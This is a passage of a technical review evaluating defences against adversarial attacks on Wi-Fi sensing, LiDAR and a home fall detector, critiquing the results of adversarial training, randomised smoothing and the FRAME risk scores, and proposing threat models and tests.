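Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, found that adversarial training helped Wi-Fi activity recognition only marginally. The defender doesn't know how strong the attacker's perturbation will be, and learning from attacked examples can interfere with learning the task itself. They instead made several altered copies of each recording, some with random noise and some with a one-step gradient attack, and penalised the model when its probabilities for the copies and the original differed. In their threat model, the attacker changes the data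 on the device or on its way to a server. Signing the data would stop changes of any size made on the network, which training cannot do.

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the commonest answer. Suppose the noise on each entry has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

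R = σ · q(p)

can then change the answer, where q(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a bell curve. If σ is 0.2 and p is 97.7 percent, q(p) is 2 and R is 0.4. If p is only 50 percent, R is zero. The system has to estimate p from a limited number of votes, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

Each vote requires one run of the model. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that a run on a small device takes between 1.12 milliseconds, for the MLP, and 446 milliseconds, for LeNet. A thousand votes would therefore take the MLP about a second, but LeNet would need more than seven minutes, which is too slow when somebody is lying on the floor and needs help.

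The guarantee covers only small changes to the model's input values. Suppose a sticker covers 5 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and changes the values there by half their range. The ℓ2 size of the change is then about 43, more than twenty times the usual limit of 2.0. An attacker who fakes a car in a LiDAR scan may add new points, and a limit on how far existing points can move doesn't cover those.

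### What the defences did for Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested both defences on their five models and four datasets. They prepared the models for perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB, then attacked them at −10 dB with 200 search steps from each of ten starting points. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers without an attack, robust accuracy is the share under attack, and certified accuracy is the share of answers that are both correct and guaranteed. The figures are percentages averaged over the models.

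| Defence and measure | Activities, NTU-Fi | Activities, CSI-Bench | People, NTU-Fi | People, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, clean | 95.2 | 84.4 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, robust | 36.3 ± 41.0 | 9.0 ± 12.6 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |
| Smoothing, clean | 93.7 | 77.8 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing, robust | 28.6 ± 40.5 | 22.5 ± 30.6 | 97.8 ± 4.0 | 99.8 ± 0.5 |
| Smoothing, certified | 82.1 ± 14.8 | 39.1 ± 16.3 | 82.5 ± 19.9 | 86.1 ± 30.9 |

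Neither defence protected activity recognition well, and the large standard deviations show that the models differed greatly. The test used perturbations at −10 dB, which have more than three times the amplitude of those at −20 dB, so the results don't refute a claim of robustness at −20 dB. The comparison also includes no undefended models under the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much the defences helped.

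For identifying people, robust accuracy is mostly higher than clean accuracy. That can't happen if both are the share of correct answers on the same recordings, since the attacker could leave the input unchanged. Most likely, the attacks on identification were again targeted, and a wrong answer counted as a successful attack only if it was the one the attacker chose.

Certified accuracy on activities is also far above robust accuracy. Since no attack within the certified radius can fool the model on a certified recording, the two figures must refer to different sizes of perturbation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report an average certified radius of 0.59 for NTU-Fi activities. Each recording has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 values, so if normalisation gives a typical value a size of 1, the whole recording has an ℓ2 norm of about 292. A perturbation at −10 dB would then have a norm of about 92, more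 than 150 times the average certified radius. At the average radius, the guarantee would cover perturbations only up to about −54 dB.

The paper concludes that smoothing gives the strongest overall security, partly because of the certificates. But against the actual attack, smoothing did better on one activity dataset and adversarial training did better on the other. A guarantee at −54 dB would also be of little use against a neighbour who transmits at −10 dB. All these attacks were digital, so the results are even weaker evidence of how the defences would perform against a transmitted signal.

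### Attackers who know the defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. A defence that stops older attacks may still fail against adaptive ones, so a fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of how the defence works.

PyCRA, a defence for sensors that send out a signal and measure what returns, failed such a test. A sensor with PyCRA stops transmitting at random moments, so any signal that still arrives must come from someone else. The attacker can't predict these silences, but the defence also relies on the attacker being slow to react. An attacker who notices a silence quickly enough can stop transmitting before the sensor takes its next reading. Barua and Al Faruque report that Shin and co-authors bypassed PyCRA with a low-cost circuit.

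*MirrorGuard* (2026) did better in its designers' adaptive tests. It protects LiDAR against an attacker who uses a reflective board to make a real object appear in the wrong place. These phantoms look unusually dark to the sensor, with 14 to 17 percent of the brightness of the background at the same distance. An attacker who knew this would look for a brighter object to reflect, although even a white parked car produced a phantom at only 13.5 percent. When the researchers raised the phantoms' brightness in the data to about twice the recorded level, MirrorGuard still detected the attack in all 18 simulated drives, as early as before. To match the background, phantoms would have to be six or seven times as bright as those recorded, so the defence has a margin unless an attacker finds a much brighter reflection.

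### Turning attack categories into risk scores

A manufacturer with a limited budget also has to decide which attacks to defend against first. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the result would be, but leave it to each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to automate the ranking. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about a particular attacker, for instance how easily they could alter the model's input digitally or physically and what they could learn from its answers. FRAME then calculates, for each attack and separately for its digital and physical versions,

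likelihood = feasibility × published success rate

It combines the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − digital)(1 − physical), then multiplies the result by the impact and by 10 to give a score of up to 10.

Scoring physical and digital access separately is sensible, but FRAME's formula makes little use of those scores. It multiplies the scores for everything an attack requires, takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Suppose three attacks score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 before physical access is included. Multiplying by 0.9 for easy access gives 0.72, 0.36 and 0.18, while multiplying by 0.1 for hard access gives 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. After the logarithms and rescaling, both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0. The published formula can therefore give a physical attack the same feasibility whether the sensor is easy or hard to reach.

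Two other formulas in FRAME look wrong. The impact score is the product of (1 − severity) over the harms an attack causes, so a single harm of severity 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, although according to the paper impact should rise with severity. To account for adversarial training, FRAME multiplies the old risk score by the attack's new success rate. If training cuts an attack's success rate from 60 to 30 percent, its risk should halve, from 6.0 to 3.0. FRAME gives 1.8 because the old score already included the 60 percent.

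A language model extracted the success rates from published papers. In a manual check of 50 records, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Papers also count success in different ways, so even accurate records would be hard to average.

Three experts rated the accuracy of FRAME's rankings for six systems at 9 out of 10 on average, but they discussed each case together after seeing FRAME's output, which may have influenced them. None of the six systems monitors a road or a room. FRAME's questions could still help the maker of a fall detector notice an attacker they had overlooked, but its scores can't replace testing.

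### Two attackers and one fall detector

Suppose the fall detector's radio chip passes CSI to a hub, a small computer that runs the model and calls the family. The manufacturer worries about a neighbour with a transmitter and about malware on the hub.

| | Neighbour | Malware on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The detector misses a fall | The detector misses a fall |
| Knowledge | The model, its time window and sampling rate, and the defences, but not the exact radio channel | Everything on the hub except keys held in hardware |
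| Entry point | The radio signal on its way to the receiver | CSI after it leaves the radio chip, the model, or the program that calls the family |
| Budget | A PSR of at most −10 dB at the receiver in any five-second window; the home's Wi-Fi must go on working | No limit on the size of a change; the hub must still appear to work |
| Timing | Cannot predict the fall, so transmits for hours | Can inspect each window before the model does and act only during a fall |
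| System outcome | No call within a minute of the fall, and no unusual false alarms | No call within a minute of the fall, and no fault warning |

Signing the CSI doesn't stop the neighbour's attack, because the signal is already false when the radio chip measures it. The manufacturer could train the model on perturbations recorded over the air, recommend shielding for the shared wall, or add a sensor that doesn't use radio, such as a floor vibration sensor. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the neighbour has to defeat both, though the family may get more false alarms. The defender also has many chances to notice the long transmission. A check with an independent 1 percent chance of detecting the attack each minute would detect it within eight hours 99 percent of the time.

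The manufacturer might claim that the detector catches at least nine falls in ten under this attack. Volunteers could test this by falling 50 times in total while a tester who knows the defences transmits from the next flat. If the claim were true, ten or more missed alarms would happen about 2.5 percent of the time, and would therefore be good evidence against it. Another 50 falls with random signals of the same power, and 50 with no transmission, would serve as controls.

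Adversarial training and smoothing are useless against the malware, since it can replace a whole recording or block the call. The manufacturer needs a protected path from the radio chip to the model, like SensorGuard-RV, and has to isolate the model and the program that makes the call from other software. The existing prototype handles four bytes at a time, so it would need changes to carry CSI. It also assumes that malware never reaches the processor's most privileged level. Its sequence numbers prove the order of the readings but not their age, so malware could hold back the readings from a fall. The protected programs should therefore send a signed, dated message every minute to a server outside the home, which should warn the family if one fails to arrive.

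The claim here might be that no other software on the hub can suppress a call without the family receiving a fault warning within two minutes. Testers would run their own code on the hub with the access that malware might gain. While volunteers fall, the testers would try to edit, replay, delay and withhold the CSI, reset the hub and block the call. A single fall that produces neither a call nor a warning would refute the claim.
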